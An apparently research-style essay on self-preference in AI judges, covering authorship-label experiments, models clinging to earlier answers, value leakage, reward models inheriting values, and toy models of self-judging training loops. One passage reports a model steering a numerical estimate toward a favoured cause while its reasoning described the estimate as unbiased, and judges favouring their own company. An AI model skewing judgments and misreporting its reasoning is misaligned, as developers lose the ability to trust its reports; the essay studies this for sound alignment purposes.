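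The results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B make it hard to believe that a judge is right to give itself extra credit. The label "your own" would be evidence of quality if the judge usually chose better than other models. But in the blind test, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own selections 0.90 points below the others, so by its own scores the label should have counted against a selection. Its label effect was instead about 0.65 points in favour of "your own", the largest of the ten.

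Chae and colleagues repeated the labelling experiment with 90 research proposals that the ten models had written and another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.196 points on a scale from 1 to 10, about 2% of the range, compared with 7% for the story selections. Novelty and excitement also rose, but feasibility fell by 0.116 points, so the label doesn't make judges more generous on every criterion. Judges may associate their own proposals with bold ideas that are hard to carry out, although the experiment doesn't test this.

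Authorship labels matter for training mainly when the candidates come from several sources and the judge can see which source produced each one. A developer can remove the labels' effect by not showing the judge who wrote each candidate.

### When the label is a name

Earlier label experiments named the models, which makes their results harder to interpret. Panickssery and colleagues labeled each summary with its source, sometimes correctly and sometimes with the two labels swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference score for its own summaries was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped ones, so it generally preferred the summary that carried its name. GPT-3.5's score shifted in the same direction but less, from 0.61 to 0.46.

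The reversal did not appear elsewhere. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4 still gave its own summaries 0.89 when the label credited them to someone else, compared with 0.94 when the label was correct. It had strongly preferred its own summaries on that dataset even without labels, and the false label was too weak to overturn that preference. On XSUM, its unlabelled preference was milder, at 0.71.

Llama 2's scores were almost identical under correct and swapped labels (0.82 and 0.83 on XSUM, 0.97 under both on CNN/DailyMail), although it had shown no preference on either dataset without labels. If Llama 2 had been responding to the named author, swapping the names should have moved its preference the other way, so something else about the longer prompt must have changed its choices.

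A GPT-4 judge that favours a text labelled "GPT-4's summary" may be favouring itself or favouring a model with a good reputation. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a short blog post for each of ten titles. The models then voted for the best post on each title, with no labels, true labels or one of two sets of false labels.

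Without labels, each model gave its own posts between 45% and 50% of its votes, where an even split would be 33%. With true labels, Claude's share for its own posts rose to 60%, while Gemini's fell to 11%. Gemini gave its own posts 51% when they were labeled as Claude's, but Claude gave its own posts only 18% when they were labeled as Gemini's.

In the figures from Saraf and colleagues, Gemini voted for its own posts far more often when it believed that Claude had written them. This contradicts their statement that, under one set of false labels, the judges favoured posts they believed to be their own. Claude's rise under true labels could also come from the reputation of its name, because the other two judges favoured posts labelled as Claude's too. With only thirty posts and three judges, the exact percentages may not carry over to other material, but chance alone is unlikely to explain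 swings of 40 points. The experiment by Chae and colleagues used anonymous labels, which rule out the effect of a model's reputation, so it is better evidence that being told "this is yours" has an effect of its own.

### Standing by an earlier answer

In a conversation, a model's earlier reply is in effect labeled as its own. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested how seeing such a reply affects a model's willingness to revise it. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, which of two latitudes was right for a given city. In a second turn, Gemma received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and gave a final answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank. Gemma could see its first answer in half of the conditions, and "xx"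 replaced it in the other half.

Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see the answer and 32.5% when it could not. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, Gemma never changed it. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

When the researchers then told Gemma that the original answer came from a different model of similar size, the effect disappeared. Gemma departed from the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. However, the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, while the original prompt had no such warning about Gemma's own answer. The warning may explain some of the difference between the two results.

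The results count against two other explanations. Gemma didn't seem to be merely copying the visible answer. On the trivial task of picking the even number from a pair, it replaced wrong answers that the researchers had substituted for its own 74.5% of the time, but changed its genuine answers only 8.8% of the time. It also didn't seem to be favoring anything written in the conversation over facts stored in its weights, because the effect was about as large when the cities were fictitious and the conversation listed all their latitudes.

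### Bias or reasonable trust

People often have good reason to stand by earlier work. An engineer who checked a calculation last week need not repeat it whenever someone asks. Similarly, if a model has information that its earlier answer came from document searches or tests it can no longer access, it can treat that answer as evidence.

In the latitude task, Gemma's first answer was a single letter, given without written reasoning and based on the same information it had in the second turn. Seeing the letter again therefore gave it no information that it couldn't work out again for itself. An independent model's answer would have been more informative, but Gemma gave extra weight to an answer only when it believed the answer was its own.

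Kumaran and colleagues made the standard precise with Bayes' rule, which gives the confidence a perfectly rational observer would have after hearing the advice. Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses a. The new confidence in b should be

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

so Gemma should stay with b, but less firmly. With blank advice its confidence should not move at all. When its answer was hidden, Gemma met this standard almost exactly, and when the answer was visible it was overconfident by 0.21.

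When advice contradicted Gemma's answer and that answer was hidden, Gemma overreacted and ended up underconfident by 0.30, compared with overconfident by only 0.09 when the answer was visible. Its bias toward its own answer offset a larger bias toward contrary advice, so hiding the answer to remove the first bias would have made Gemma easier to talk out of correct answers. Seeing its own answer protected GPT-4o less. It changed a visible answer in only 0.7% of cases after blank advice, but in 83.8% after contrary advice.

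### The same mistake in two places

Instead of changing what a model is told about the author, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, moved the text. He placed the same error either in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which it then answered. The errors ranged from wrong answers to trivial questions to faulty steps in mathematical solutions. His measure of the "blind spot" is

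1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error is in the user's message, but in only 28% when the error is in its own reply, its blind spot is the relative drop, 65%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without special training in step-by-step reasoning was 64.5%.

This is a large effect, but it doesn't show that models favor their own work. A user's message invites a response, whereas a model continuing its own reply hasn't been asked to review anything. Tsui limits his claim to the text's role in the conversation for a related reason. His design can't separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of where it appears. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests that it came more from not checking by habit than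 from a bias against contradicting themselves. Typical training examples for such models contain few corrections. Further training of one Llama model on 5,306 examples, most of them with corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76%, and models already trained to reason step by step had a small blind spot or none.

The errors in the main test were also planted. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Moving a mistake into a user's message therefore usually did not help the model see it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends that models review their work in a new session, where it would look like someone else's, but it treats the benefit of this as a hypothesis and does not measure the blind spot.

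Neither Kumaran and colleagues nor Tsui asked a model to grade its earlier reply, so their results concern revision and confidence more than judging in the usual sense. They still matter for the first phase of Constitutional AI, where the model revises its own replies. Reluctance to change those replies would leave more of the model's first answers in the training data, and this effect would not cancel out as a uniform bonus does. An explicit request for criticism probably weakens that reluctance. A developer can test how much by having the model revise the same reply twice, once presented as its own and once as a stranger's, and comparing the revisions.

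## Whether a judge favours its own value positions

Most of the experiments described so far used summaries, mathematics, code or general user requests. Some of their findings should carry over to questions of value, because a judge can favour familiar wording, or text labelled as its own, whatever the text is about. It is harder to say how much of that preference would be undeserved. Researchers measured this against oracle labels, such as whether a program passes its tests, and no test shows whether the law should let a doctor help a patient die.

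A panel of models can't easily serve as a neutral reference, because its members may share the judge's leanings. *MillStone* (2025), a study of how readily arguments change models' positions on controversial issues, reviews several earlier studies that gave models political questionnaires. All of them found a broadly centre-left lean by US standards.

### Two judges and two essays

Suppose two essays on euthanasia are equally well argued, one for legalising it and one against. One judge supports legalisation and another opposes it. Each gives the higher mark to the essay it agrees with.

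The case for calling this bias is that the essays differ only in their conclusions, so both should get the same mark for quality of argument. School debate judges are expected to give a high mark to a good case for a position they reject. The two model judges read the same texts and disagree only because of views they already held, so a developer who replaced one with the other would reverse the ranking.

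The case against is that holding a view involves believing that arguments for the opposite view go wrong somewhere. A judge that opposes euthanasia might think that an essay in favour gives too little weight to the pressure on vulnerable patients. A false premise makes an essay worse, just as a false step makes a proof worse, however elegant the rest is. A judge that ignored its own moral views entirely could not mark down an eloquent defence of slavery. *EigenBench* (2025), a method for ranking models by how well they fit a written set of values, uses similar reasoning. It gives more weight to the verdicts of models that fit the values better, assuming that they are also better at judging whether other models fit them.

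Whether a judge is wrong to favour its own value positions depends on what it was asked to do. If it was asked to grade the quality of an argument, favouring the conclusion it agrees with is an error. If it is choosing answers for a model that should follow a particular constitution, agreement with that constitution is part of what it should reward. The difficult case is when the judge is asked only "Which answer is better?" about a question that divides the model's users. If moral questions have correct answers, one judge's preference may be justified, but nobody can supply a ground-truth label that both sides would accept.

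*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by defining leakage as a model's values influencing its answer contrary to the user's explicit or implied preferences. To apply this definition, a researcher needs to know what the user wanted but doesn't need to decide who is right about euthanasia.

A developer can also measure how much weight a judge puts on the conclusion by gradually weakening the essay whose conclusion the judge favours, removing evidence or adding gaps in the logic until the judge switches to the other essay. A judge that marks only the argument should switch as soon as the damage is noticeable. If it takes more damage to make the judge switch, the judge is putting more weight on the conclusion.

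Finding two equally good essays to start from is difficult in practice, and human readers would have to do much of the matching. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) had models compare arguments in pairs and converted their choices into rankings. The best correlation with human rankings was 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the measure. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) gave models strong and weak arguments for and against a position, and the models' ratings did not reliably reflect which were strong.

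### Conclusion, author or style

A judge that prefers its own essay on euthanasia may favour the essay's conclusion, its style, or the fact that the judge wrote it. These usually occur together, because a model's essay tends to present the model's view in its usual wording.

A judge can favour an essay that shares its value position without recognising the essay as its own. As with multiple-choice questions, it may just be giving the same answer when it judges as when it wrote. A reader commenting on the study by Panickssery and colleagues made this point about subjective questions, on which two copies of the same model are more likely to agree than two different models are.

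To separate the three, an experimenter needs essays in which they don't always occur together. The judge's model and a second model could each write one essay for each side, and the judge could then mark all four without knowing who wrote them. This table shows invented marks for a judge that supports legalisation.

| Author | Essay for legalisation | Essay against |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's model | 6.0 | 5.0 |
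| Another model | 5.8 | 4.8 |

Agreement raises the score by 1.0 point here (across a row) and authorship raises it by 0.2 (down a column). An ordinary test of self-preference would let each model choose its own position. If the other model opposes legalisation, the test compares 6.0 with 4.8, and the difference of 1.2 points counts as self-preference even though most of it comes from agreement. If the other model supports legalisation, the test compares 6.0 with 5.8 and does not show the effect of agreement.

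The 0.2-point difference for authorship could still come from style. A third model could test this by rewriting all four essays in one style while keeping their arguments. If the difference disappears, style was the likely cause. Roytburg and colleagues held the conclusion constant in a similar way on factual questions by comparing matching wrong answers.

Models may also argue better for one side than the other. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Yet a language model judge rated arguments that contradicted the writer's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. In the table, such a preference would raise the mark for the judge's own essay against legalisation and make agreement look less important than it is. Adding a second model with the opposite view would help, because its essay for legalisation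 would get a similar boost. Averaging the two rows would cancel the boosts if they were equally large.

No study appears to have made this comparison with a judge's own answers to contested value questions. There is better evidence about style. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared 550 pairs of essays from 140 public debates, each pairing a person's essay with a model's essay that made an equivalent main argument. A judge that scored argument quality favoured the model's essay in 96.2% of debates when it read the full essays, but in only 62.7% when it read just the main arguments. Disagreement with the person's main argument can't explain the higher figure, which must come from something else in the full essays, such as their wording, structure or supporting points. Because the study compared models with people, it does not show whether the judge would favour its own essay over another model's.

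The same judge preferred essays with common arguments to those with rare ones in 62.0% of debates when people wrote the essays and 63.7% when models did. *Argument Collapse* suggests that evaluators may tend to favour widely held views. A model trained on such verdicts could lose unusual positions even if the judge did not favour its own positions.

### Judges with different leanings

Judges with different politics can agree on a text's political leaning. *PoliticsBench* (2026), which tests models' political values through role play, chose three judges based on their measured leanings. Grok-4.1 was furthest right, GPT-4.1-mini was furthest left and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was near the centre. They scored how far left or right each response leaned, and their agreement was between 0.84 and 0.91 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

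The judges also scored three control responses, with positive numbers for the left and negative numbers for the right. A clearly left-leaning response averaged 50.1, a clearly right-leaning one −62.3 and a balanced one 15.5. The judges' scores for the balanced response hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 1.59. If each judge had treated its own position as the centre, GPT-4.1-mini should have scored that response as right-wing and Grok should have scored it as left-wing. The average of 15.5 means that either the response leaned slightly left or the judges all place the centre slightly to the right of it.

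This is reassuring about judges that classify political text, but PoliticsBench did not test which responses the judges considered better. A judge can identify a position accurately and still give it a lower score.

Another precaution is to hide details that might trigger a judge's preferences. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 checked pairs of answers about international conflicts for inconsistencies and named any country these favoured. Masking the countries' identities had only a minor effect on the scores, and a second judge, GLM-4.7, ranked the models consistently with the first. Masking works here because a judge can spot a double standard without knowing which countries are involved. An essay's conclusion is much harder to hide from a judge that has to assess the argument for it.

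Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had language models with different trained characters score the same stories. A judge's character shifted its scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Judges were no better at recognising the character of the model that wrote a story when that model came from their own family.

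These results are compatible because a judge's character can affect its marks with little or no self-preference. A stern judge might take a point off every story, without favouring stern authors. A warm judge might reward warmth in stories by authors of every character. Only the warm judge would change which stories rank highest. A story may also show little of its author's character, whereas an essay on euthanasia usually states a position. A judge's agreement with that position could therefore matter more than Garg's slight effect suggests.

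### Values that enter without notice

Betley and colleagues tested whether models keep their values out of a task when the user wants them to. In one experiment, which resembles pairwise judging, models first rated 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100 by how much they liked them. In new conversations, the researchers then asked the models to choose at random between two activities for a group of friends and explicitly told them to ignore any preferences.

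For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model chose it was 0.82. When the model had a clock, which it could have used as a source of random digits, the correlation was still 0.53, because it often decided what the digits meant after seeing them. With a coin-flip tool, which leaves less room for interpretation, the correlation fell to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.

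The ratings may partly reflect what the models thought would be good for the friends, since the models' ratings of user welfare were very similar. Even so, the friends had asked for a random choice. A judge choosing between two equally good essays is in a similar position, because its own preference can decide the choice when the stated criteria don't.

In another experiment, models estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unaffected model would land on the good side half the time. Betley and colleagues calculated

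bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5)

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, meaning they took the good side about 90% of the time. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16.

The models' written reasoning often gave a false account of this. In one case, where an estimate below 40 million would trigger the donation to the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million spots and kept lowering its assumptions until it reached 36 million. Its summarised reasoning described the estimate as honest and unaffected by the bet. Qwen3.6 more often said openly that it was aiming for the good cause. A judge that behaved as Claude did here could adjust its marks for clarity and evidence until the essay it preferred won, and a developer who read its reasons would not notice.

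Values can also affect which evidence a model mentions. Betley and colleagues posed as a user choosing between an interesting job and a better-paid but duller one, and asked for relevant research. When the duller job was at Anthropic, 50% of answers from the company's model Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can make their work more meaningful, compared with 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic for the duller job. OpenAI's models showed no bias towards their own company, and Gemini showed a slight bias against Google.

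In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, working as coding agents, picked the best of four answers to each question in a file. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but the file randomly attributed them to two older Claude models and two older GPT models. An unbiased judge would pick each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 picked the answer labelled Claude 3 Opus 37% of the time and the one labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time. GPT-5.4 favoured answers labelled GPT-4o over those labelled Claude 3 Opus on general requests but not on proofs.

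Both judges also favoured the labels of more capable models, so the effect is probably partly due to using the label as a shortcut for quality. But the judges' ratings of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o did not match their choices between the two, and Betley and colleagues think that loyalty to the company may explain some of the difference. Telling both agents to load only the question and answer columns removed the bias. The same instruction would not work for a value position, because the position is part of the answer.

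Comparisons between developers call for caution because Betley and colleagues designed most of the tasks while testing Claude models. A model may also score low because it has weaker preferences about the outcome, rather than because it is better at setting them aside. No task involved grading answers to a contested moral question.

### Values that reward models inherit

Many developers train models on scores from a reward model instead of verdicts from a prompted judge. They usually make the reward model by retraining a language model on people's choices between answers so that it outputs a score. The reward model doesn't write answers, so it has none of its own to favour, but it can retain values from the original language model.

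*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. The researchers had the models score single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and compared how the models ranked words about agency (individual achievement, such as "success") and communion (relationships with others, such as "love").

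Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When the prompts asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Llama-based models favoured agency only relative to Gemma-based models. Their ten highest-scoring words included, on average, 3.67 about communion and 2.33 about agency, compared with five and none for Gemma-based models.

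The language models themselves showed the same split before anyone turned them into reward models. To find the words that best distinguish two models, Christian and colleagues used

score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the probability that Gemma gives a word and q is the probability that Llama gives it. The first factor keeps very unlikely words from dominating. A word that rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a large ratio, but neither model would ever say it, so its score is close to zero. In one comparison, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

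Llama may reward "Freedom" because it values freedom or because it assigns the word a high probability as an answer, and with one-word answers there may be no difference between the two. The reversal on negative prompts rules out a general preference for agency words, but the language models' probabilities also reversed, so the reversal doesn't distinguish the two explanations. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar patterns in longer answers, but that work did not test whether a reward model prefers a well-argued essay for one value over an equally good essay for another.

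Human preference data weakened the inherited difference. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same data and settings. With about 77,000 human preferences, the gap narrowed early, then stabilised about a third of the way through training without closing. Roughly 100,000 preferences from another dataset removed most of the gap, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 preferences.

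A large gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 preferences. The training method was designed to preserve the language model's ability to write, and it may have preserved the model's values too. How much human feedback a developer needs therefore seems to depend on the starting model, the training method and the value in question.

Some values may come from fine-tuning rather than pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text. One study that *MillStone* reviews found that models were fairly neutral politically after pretraining and leaned left only after fine-tuning. Fulay and colleagues observed political bias in reward models in 2024 but, as Christian and colleagues note, did not determine its source. A developer who builds a reward model from a fine-tuned chat model could pass on values from both stages.

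## How a self-judging loop could fix an early value position

Reward models can inherit values from the language models they are built from. In a self-judging loop, this could happen in every round, because each judge is the model in training or its direct predecessor. Suppose a model, when asked about the law, argues for legalising euthanasia in 55% of its answers and against it in the other 45%. If the model judges these answers and trains on the verdicts, the split could stay the same, drift to one side or become more even.

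A position persists if the model takes it about as often after training as before, and training amplifies it if the model takes it more often. The outcome depends on the starting point if models that begin with different positions end with different positions after otherwise identical training.

A model's early value position can persist without growing stronger. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) considers a model that learns in each round to imitate a mix of outputs from its earlier versions. If the proportions of the mix stay fixed and the imitation is perfect, the model stops changing, so models that began with different positions would keep them.

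A position can also grow regardless of where the model starts. A rubric that rewards arguments for legalisation would push a model towards 100% whether it began at 55% or 30%. Growth alone therefore doesn't show that the loop fixed the model's first position. To test that, the experimenter has to vary where the model starts.

### The argument and its weak points

The argument that self-preference could entrench a model's first values has four premises:

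1. The judge overrates its own outputs.
2. Some of the undeserved credit goes to the value positions in those outputs.
3. Training rewards what this judge prefers, and the next judge descends from the resulting model.
4. Signals from outside the loop are too weak to correct the result.

If all four conditions hold, a model that slightly favors one value position rewards answers that express it, learns to give more of them, and then favors that position more strongly when it judges the next round.

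The main objection to the first premise is that the bias may be small. The control by Roytburg and colleagues removed about 90% of it on average, and some judges underrate their own answers. But those studies compare a judge's answers with other models'. The outcome of a loop without outside candidates depends on whether the judge favours some of its own answers over others.

The evidence for the second premise is limited. Most of the evidence on familiar wording concerns summaries and general requests, and no study appears to have isolated a judge's preference for its own answers to contested value questions. If the judge gives undeserved credit to cheerful openings, the loop will make the model more cheerful without changing its view of euthanasia. However, Christian and colleagues found in the reward models they examined that value differences can persist when a language model is turned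 into a judge, at least in one-word answers.

The third premise holds for only some training methods. It holds for the loop in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, where each round starts from the previous round's model and trains on that model's verdicts. An earlier method used the same sequence of models but judged outputs with a fixed outside reward model, so training in one round didn't change the judge in the next. A developer can also start each round from the original model, so that trained weights don't carry over between rounds.

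One objection to the fourth premise is that real training includes a good deal of outside information, such as human preferences, written principles and tasks with checkable answers. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) studies models that train repeatedly on a mixture of generated and real data. If the real data keep coming from the same biased source, the models converge on that source's distribution, including its bias, regardless of where they started. However, the proof concerns models that imitate data and does not include a judge.

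Outside information also has to be relevant to the value in question. Checking proofs or code with a program in every round, for example, provides no information about euthanasia. Human preferences can do more, but in the experiments by Christian and colleagues, how much of the inherited difference those preferences removed depended on the dataset and the starting model.

### Why a bonus for "mine" cancels

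The first premise needs the most revision, because the most obvious kind of self-preference has no effect when every candidate comes from the same model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the standard formula for the best model that training can reach when it balances reward against a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

new probability = reference probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

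Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1.

A bonus of c for every answer multiplies each unnormalized probability and Z by the same factor, e^(c/β), so it cancels out, as it does when an algorithm subtracts the average reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward changes neither the judge's predicted preferences nor the model that maximizes the training objective.

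A judge that strongly favours its own answers over GPT-5's can therefore run a loop in which this favouritism has no effect. Labelling answers "you wrote this" also has no effect, provided every candidate carries the label. Capped scores are a partial exception. If two answers deserve 3 and 4 out of 5 and the judge adds 2 to each, both get a 5, which erases a real difference between them. That weakens the training signal without favouring either position.

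A bonus for likely text doesn't cancel out when a model judges its own answers, because some answers are more typical of the model than others and get a larger bonus. Graded recognition, in which an answer earns more credit the more it seems like the judge's own work, would have a similar effect. So would agreement, if the judge gives higher marks to essays whose conclusions match its own.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, work out what a preference for typical text does in a single round of training. They write the reward as

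reward = true quality + α × log(reference probability)

where α measures the pull of typical text. Putting this into the formula above raises each reference probability to the power 1 + α/β, in addition to the effect of true quality. Likely answers become more likely and unlikely ones less so. Where several answers are equally good, typicality decides between them. Contested value questions could often be of this kind, if the judge's instructions favour neither side.

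*Verbalized Sampling*, by Zhang and colleagues, reports the same preference for typical answers in human raters. The paper measures how far the more typical answer was also rated more helpful in 6,874 pairs that raters had marked as equally correct. Its estimates of α, the strength of this preference, were 0.57 with one base model as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, and clear writing tends to be predictable, so some of this preference may be deserved. Even so, replacing the model judge with people may not remove the preference for typical answers.

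### A toy model of the loop

A toy model with invented numbers can show how a pull towards familiar answers competes with an outside signal. Let p be the share of a model's answers that take position A, with all the others taking position B. The model's lean is the log-odds

L = log(p / (1 − p))

which is 0 at 50%, about 0.2 at 55% and about −0.2 at 45%. The judge's average reward for A exceeds its reward for B by

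gap = sL + g

where s is the pull of familiarity and g is the outside signal, such as a rubric that slightly favours A. The familiarity term favours whichever position the model already takes more often.

Under the formula from Rafailov and colleagues, training adds the gap to the log-odds after dividing it by β. Writing b for 1/β, the size of the step, gives

L(next) = L + b(sL + g)

for continual training, in which each round starts from the last round's model and uses it as the judge. With both s and g at zero, the position simply persists. With g above zero and no familiarity pull, every model moves towards A wherever it began.

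The familiarity pull creates a tipping point at L = −g/s, where it balances the outside signal. If s is 0.2 and g is 0.1, the tipping point is −0.5, or about 38% of answers for A. A model that starts above this point moves towards A, but one that starts below it ends at B, even though the outside signal favours A in every round. For example, a model that starts at 30% has a lean of −0.85. Familiarity contributes −0.17 to the gap and the outside signal contributes 0.10, so the model moves slightly further towards B, which strengthens the familiarity pull in the next round.

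Such a model also becomes harder to correct. At 30%, an outside signal above 0.17 would reverse its drift. By the time it gives B in 99.9% of its answers, its lean is −6.9, and the signal would have to exceed 1.38. A developer who notices the problem that late needs a signal about eight times as strong as the one that would have worked at the start.

### Restarting the model or freezing the judge

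A developer can change the loop by training the original model afresh in each round, using verdicts from the last round's model. The formula becomes

L(next) = L(start) + b(sL + g)

Each round now adds its gap to the same starting value, so the gaps from earlier rounds no longer add up. If bs is below 1, L settles at (L(start) + bg) / (1 − bs). With bs at 0.2 and no outside signal, a model that starts at 55% for A ends at only 56%. If bs is 1 or more, the lean can keep growing even though each round restarts from the same value.

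Another option is to train continually but keep the original model as the judge. The gap then stays at its initial value, so the lean changes by the same amount in every round. The table compares the three designs after ten rounds, with s = 0.2, g = 0.1 and b = 1.

| Share for A at the start | Continual training, judge updates | Continual training, judge frozen | Model restarts each round |
|---|---|---|---|
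| 30% | 7% | 18% | 28% |
| 45% | 79% | 60% | 47% |
| 55% | 98% | 83% | 59% |

Freezing the judge slows the drift and makes it easier to correct later, but doesn't move the tipping point, because the first gap already determines the direction. For the model that started at 30%, an outside signal above 0.17 would reverse the drift at any time if the judge were frozen. With an updating judge, the signal would have to exceed 0.53 by the tenth round.

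Restarting prevents most of the correction as well as most of the amplification. The model that started at 45% ends at 47%, whereas under continual training the outside signal would have carried it well past 50%. A restarted loop can therefore largely preserve an early position without strengthening it. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast between continual and restarted DPO in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, although they always labeled the newer model's answers as preferred instead of using a judge.

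The toy model leaves out a limit on both drift and correction. Training can compare the two positions only if the model produces both. Two answers to the same prompt disagree half the time if the model takes each position equally often, but only about 2% of the time if it takes one of them 1% of the time. A rubric that favours the rare position then has few examples to reward. The developer could add examples from another source, but that would also bring back the judge's bonus for its own answers.

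### A proof that the starting point fades

Fu and colleagues prove a result that seems to contradict the toy model. In their version of the loop, dependence on the initial model decays exponentially with the number of rounds. They present this as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases.

Their reward is the model's own log-probability for an answer, so in the toy model's terms it consists entirely of familiarity (s = 1, g = 0). Each round that reaches the exact optimum raises every answer's probability to the power 1 + b and rescales the results to add up to 1.

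With two possible answers and b equal to 1, this squares the odds in every round. If a model starts with a 55% chance of giving an answer, that chance rises to 60%, 69%, 83% and 96% over four rounds. If another model starts at 45%, its chance falls to 40%, 31%, 17% and 4%. The leading answer never changes within a model, and these two models, which started ten points apart, end up strongly favoring opposite answers.

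The proof doesn't contradict this, because the quantity that it tracks contains no information about which answer leads. Fu and colleagues describe the initial model by its condition number, κ, the average over prompts of

1 / (probability of the model's most likely answer)

A model that gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.55 has a κ of about 1.8, whether that answer supports or opposes legalisation. κ is very large if the model instead spreads its probability thinly over thousands of answers. Only the influence of a diffuse start, in which the model had no clear favourite, decays.

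The theorem's measure of success is also internal. It limits how often the final model gives its favourite answer a probability below a chosen threshold, such as 90%. A model that became certain of a terrible answer to every prompt would count as a success. The first step of the proof compares the new model with one that always gives the initial model's favourite answer, so the proof relies on the starting preference that the conclusion seems to remove. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds make the model consistent with itself and don't aim at any outside preference.

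Even the decay is weaker than it sounds. Leaving aside factors that don't depend on the number of rounds, T, their limit on the failure rate is proportional to

1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)

where n is the number of training examples per round and c is the lowest probability that any model in the series gives its favourite answer on any prompt. Only the second term shrinks as T grows. But the series includes the initial model, so 1/c can't be smaller than κ, and the first term is at least as large as the second from the beginning. Running more rounds can at most halve the total. A diffuse start also keeps its influence through c.

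The result also means that this reward fixes the position in the model's most likely answer, which may not be the position it took most often, because different answers can express the same position. Suppose a model supports legalisation in 60% of its answers, divided equally among ten different essays, and opposes it in the other 40% with a single stock reply. Each essay has a probability of 6%, so the stock reply is the most likely answer. After one round with b equal to 1, the model opposes legalisation 82% of the time.

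The toy model leaves out this possibility because it treats each position as a single answer. A prompted judge that responds to conclusions would behave more like the toy model, while a judge that responds only to the probability of the whole text would behave more like the example with the stock reply. Length also matters because a longer text usually has a lower total probability, but a judge may respond to something closer to the average probability per token.

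### When confidence is worth amplifying

Making a model more confident in the answers it rates most highly can be useful. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls this sharpening. The idea is that a model may contain knowledge it doesn't reliably use. If its highest-rated answers are also its best ones, training it to produce them more often will improve it without new information from outside.

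*When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) finds that a model's initial reasoning ability determines whether unsupervised reinforcement learning is stable and succeeds. Researchers can check whether a model's confident answers to mathematics problems tend to be correct, but they have no answer key for a question like euthanasia, where a 55% lean toward one position may reflect only which arguments were more common in the training data.

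He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse sharpening by majority vote. The model answers the same question many times, and training gives a reward of 1 to answers that agree with the majority and 0 to the rest. They prove that if the majority answer stays the same and each round of training makes it more likely, the model converges on its initial majority answer.

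Majority voting can amplify a small lead much faster than the reward in Fu and colleagues' proof, because the winning answer gets the full reward however narrowly it won. If training reached the optimum in every round with β equal to 1, a lead of 51% would grow to 74%, 88% and 95% over three rounds. With log-probability as the reward, it would reach only 58% by the third round. The analysis by He and colleagues doesn't cover self-rewarding methods for general tasks, but a judge that only picks the better answer could behave similarly. If it nearly always picks the more typical of two essays, a tiny difference in typicality produces the same verdict as a large one.

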